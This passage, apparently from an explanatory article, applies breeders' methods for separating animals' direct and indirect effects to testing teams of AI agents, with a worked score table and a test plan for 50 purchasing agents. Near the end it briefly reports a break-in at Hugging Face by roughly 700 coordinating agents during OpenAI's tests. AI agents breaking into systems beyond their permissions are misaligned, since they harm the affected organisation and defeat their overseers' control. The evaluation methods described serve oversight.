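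They then repeated the analysis using only each cage's total survival time. The estimate of V(T) hardly changed (1,979), but they could no longer separate direct from indirect effects, because a cage total includes both. In simulations, cage totals gave estimates of V(T) about twice as precise when each cage held one family instead of four.

The same reasoning could apply to teams of AI models. Suppose two models, A and B, work in teams of three, and each agent gets a score for its own tasks.

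| Team | Each A's score | Each B's score | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 48 | – | 144 |
| A, A, B | 52 | 42 | 146 |
| A, B, B | 56 | 46 | 148 |
| B, B, B | – | 50 | 150 |

In both mixed teams, A outscores B by 10 points, so a company that ranked individual agents would choose A. The direct effect is the difference in score between an A and a B that each have two B teammates. They score 56 and 50, so A's direct effect relative to B is 6. The indirect effect is the difference in score between a B with one A teammate and a B with none. They score 46 and 50, so each A lowers each teammate's score by 4 points. A's total effect is 6 + 2 × (−4) = −2, so the team total falls by 2 points for every B that an A replaces.

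Ten models can form 220 different teams of three if a team can include the same model more than once. An engineer would not have to run them all, because the calculation needs only about 20 numbers, a direct and an indirect effect for each model. Running a random selection of teams on the same tasks would be enough to estimate these numbers by regression. This is easier than breeding research in one way, because breeders have to infer an animal's effects partly from its relatives, whereas an engineer can put exact copies of a model in as many teams as needed.

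No published study appears to have separated direct and indirect effects in mixed teams of AI models in this way, though the idea is familiar outside breeding. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), a study of debates between agents, cites psychologists' models that separate a person's own influence on their behaviour from their partner's. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) comes close to the experiment by pairing models with partners of different sizes. The two agents' average score improved when the partner was larger, but the gain may have come from the larger partner's own score, the other agent's or both.

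The method has two limits when applied to AI. First, many teams of agents produce one joint answer, such as a finished program, which provides no meaningful score for each agent. An engineer could then estimate only total effects, as with the cage totals. Second, the method assumes that effects simply add up. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves that a single fixed number for each agent cannot account for a group's results if the agents' contributions depend on which others are present. For example, two models might cause harm only when they are combined. The engineer can check for this by testing how well the estimates predict the scores of teams that were not used to make them.

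Breeders also check their estimates by forming new groups. *Indirect Genetic Effects and Housing Conditions in Relation to Aggressive Behaviour* (Camerlink, Turner and colleagues, 2013) describes 480 pigs bred from parents with either good or bad estimated effects on their pen mates' growth. The estimates differed by 3.6 g of growth a day for each pen mate, or 18 g a day across a pig's five pen mates in a pen of six. Pigs with good estimates did less one-sided biting, but they fought as often and had no fewer skin wounds. An estimate can therefore identify pigs that help their pen mates grow without showing how they do so.

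### A test plan for AI systems

A company might plan to run 50 copies of a purchasing agent after testing one copy and finding that it gets good prices and follows the rules. The company could then test the group as follows.

The company should first decide what it wants from all 50 agents together and measure that directly, for example by the total spent and the number of orders that arrive on time. It will usually need more than one measure. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents that made a medical AI team's diagnoses more accurate also lowered the team's ethics score. The company also needs a control in which the same 50 agents do the same work without affecting one another. If the results are equally bad in the control, the problem comes from the agents themselves or the task, not from the interaction between agents.

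The next step is to vary the number of agents. In the naming game, one of the reversals that Flint and colleagues found appeared only in groups of six or more, so a test with four agents would have missed it. Varying the group size also shows whether each agent's effect on the others weakens in larger groups. *Models with indirect genetic effects depending on group sizes* used simulated animals to confirm that breeders can measure this weakening, and more precisely when group sizes differ more.

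Each group size needs enough repetitions. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) tested mixed groups of two to 17 agents, but ran only one to three sessions of each combination. The mix of models also changed with group size, so these sessions alone cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the mix.

The company should then compare 50 copies with a mixture of models. A fair comparison needs a separate group of copies for each model in the mixture, as *Collective Emergent Alignment* (2026) illustrates. It tested teams of three on two question sets, MuSiQue and 2Wiki, and scored their answers from 0 to 1. One team had one copy of one model and two copies of another.

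| Mixed team compared with | MuSiQue | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of the first model | −0.042 | +0.072 |
| Three copies of the second model | +0.030 | −0.027 |

All four differences are statistically significant. The mixed team scores between the two controls each time, so someone who used only one control could conclude from a single test that mixing helps or that it harms, depending on the control. A weighted average of the two single-model teams' scores predicts the mixed team's score to within about 0.006, so there is little sign here that combining these models has any special effect. This experiment tested correct answers, and a mixture could still behave differently in a market or a negotiation.

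Finally, the company can remove or replace one agent and run the whole group again. Replacing it with a standard model keeps the group the same size, and the change in the group's result is a difference reward like the one for drivers on a crowded road. *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?* (2026) does this in a simulated software team by giving one member a weaker model.

An agent's measured contribution to a team depends on whether the agent is removed or replaced. A team may fail without a coordinator but work nearly as well with a weaker one. Lu and colleagues tried both methods with teams of GPT-5.4 agents on PlanCraft, a planning test based on Minecraft. In teams with a coordinator, removal concentrated the credit on a few essential roles, while replacement with another model spread it much more evenly.

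Asking a language model to predict the effect of the removal takes fewer resources but is unreliable. On PlanCraft, the predictions were wrong in 30 to 52 per cent of cases. The model mostly predicted success where the team failed, and more capable models were not consistently more accurate.

Removing one agent at a time can also miss a group effect. Lu and colleagues found that this method identified the most important agents as well as methods that test many combinations, with a fraction of the computation. But *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that if every agent has a duplicate, removing any one changes nothing, so none of them appears to contribute. Chidichimo found the same problem with repeated messages. With 50 copies of one agent, the company should therefore replace several at once, perhaps 5, 25 and 45 in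 separate tests, which amounts to a saturation design.

### What current evaluations cover

Published research covers only part of this plan. According to Flint and colleagues, most studies compare a single agent with a group of one fixed size. Their own study varied group size but did not mix models. Lu and colleagues removed and replaced agents, but only in teams of at most six working on a set task.

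The International AI Safety Report 2025, cited by Flint and colleagues, warned that systems of many interacting agents could fail in ways that tests of single agents do not reveal. The research papers do not show how often AI companies and government institutes run group tests before a release. Readers of an evaluation report can check whether it goes beyond a pass rate for single agents by giving the number of agents that interacted, saying whether they were copies, and measuring what they did as a group.

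The investigation into the break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests counted roughly 700 participating agents. Chidichimo writes that the volume of messages made it difficult to work out which agents were responsible. Scoring each agent on its assigned task would not have measured the coordination, so anyone running many agents at once needs to record their communication, even when testing something else.

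### False alarms

A group can change without anyone being worse off. When a population in the naming game settles on one of two equally good words, it loses all its variety, but agreement was the purpose of the game. Fifty purchasing agents that all write dates in the same format are easier to work with than 50 that use different formats. The loss matters if the shared choice is worse than the alternative, or if somebody needed the variety. For instance, a fall in pass@k does not harm a user who only sees one answer. A tester who decides in advance who would be harmed, and how, can avoid treating every fall in variety as a fault.

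Harmful changes can also have causes other than interaction. If one team of agents gets harder tasks, all its members will score badly, and the regression described above may wrongly indicate that they harm one another. *Longitudinal analysis of direct and indirect effects on average daily gain*, a study of rabbits, warns that indirect effects are easy to confuse with conditions that a whole group shares. Giving every team the same tasks removes much of this risk.

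Outside the laboratory, a shared response to news or a software update can also be mistaken for interaction. Suppose the 50 purchasing agents all begin to favour one supplier. They may be copying one another, or the supplier may have cut its prices. The company can test this by giving the new price list to agents that cannot see one another's orders. If these agents switch to the same supplier at the same rate, the price cut alone could explain the change.
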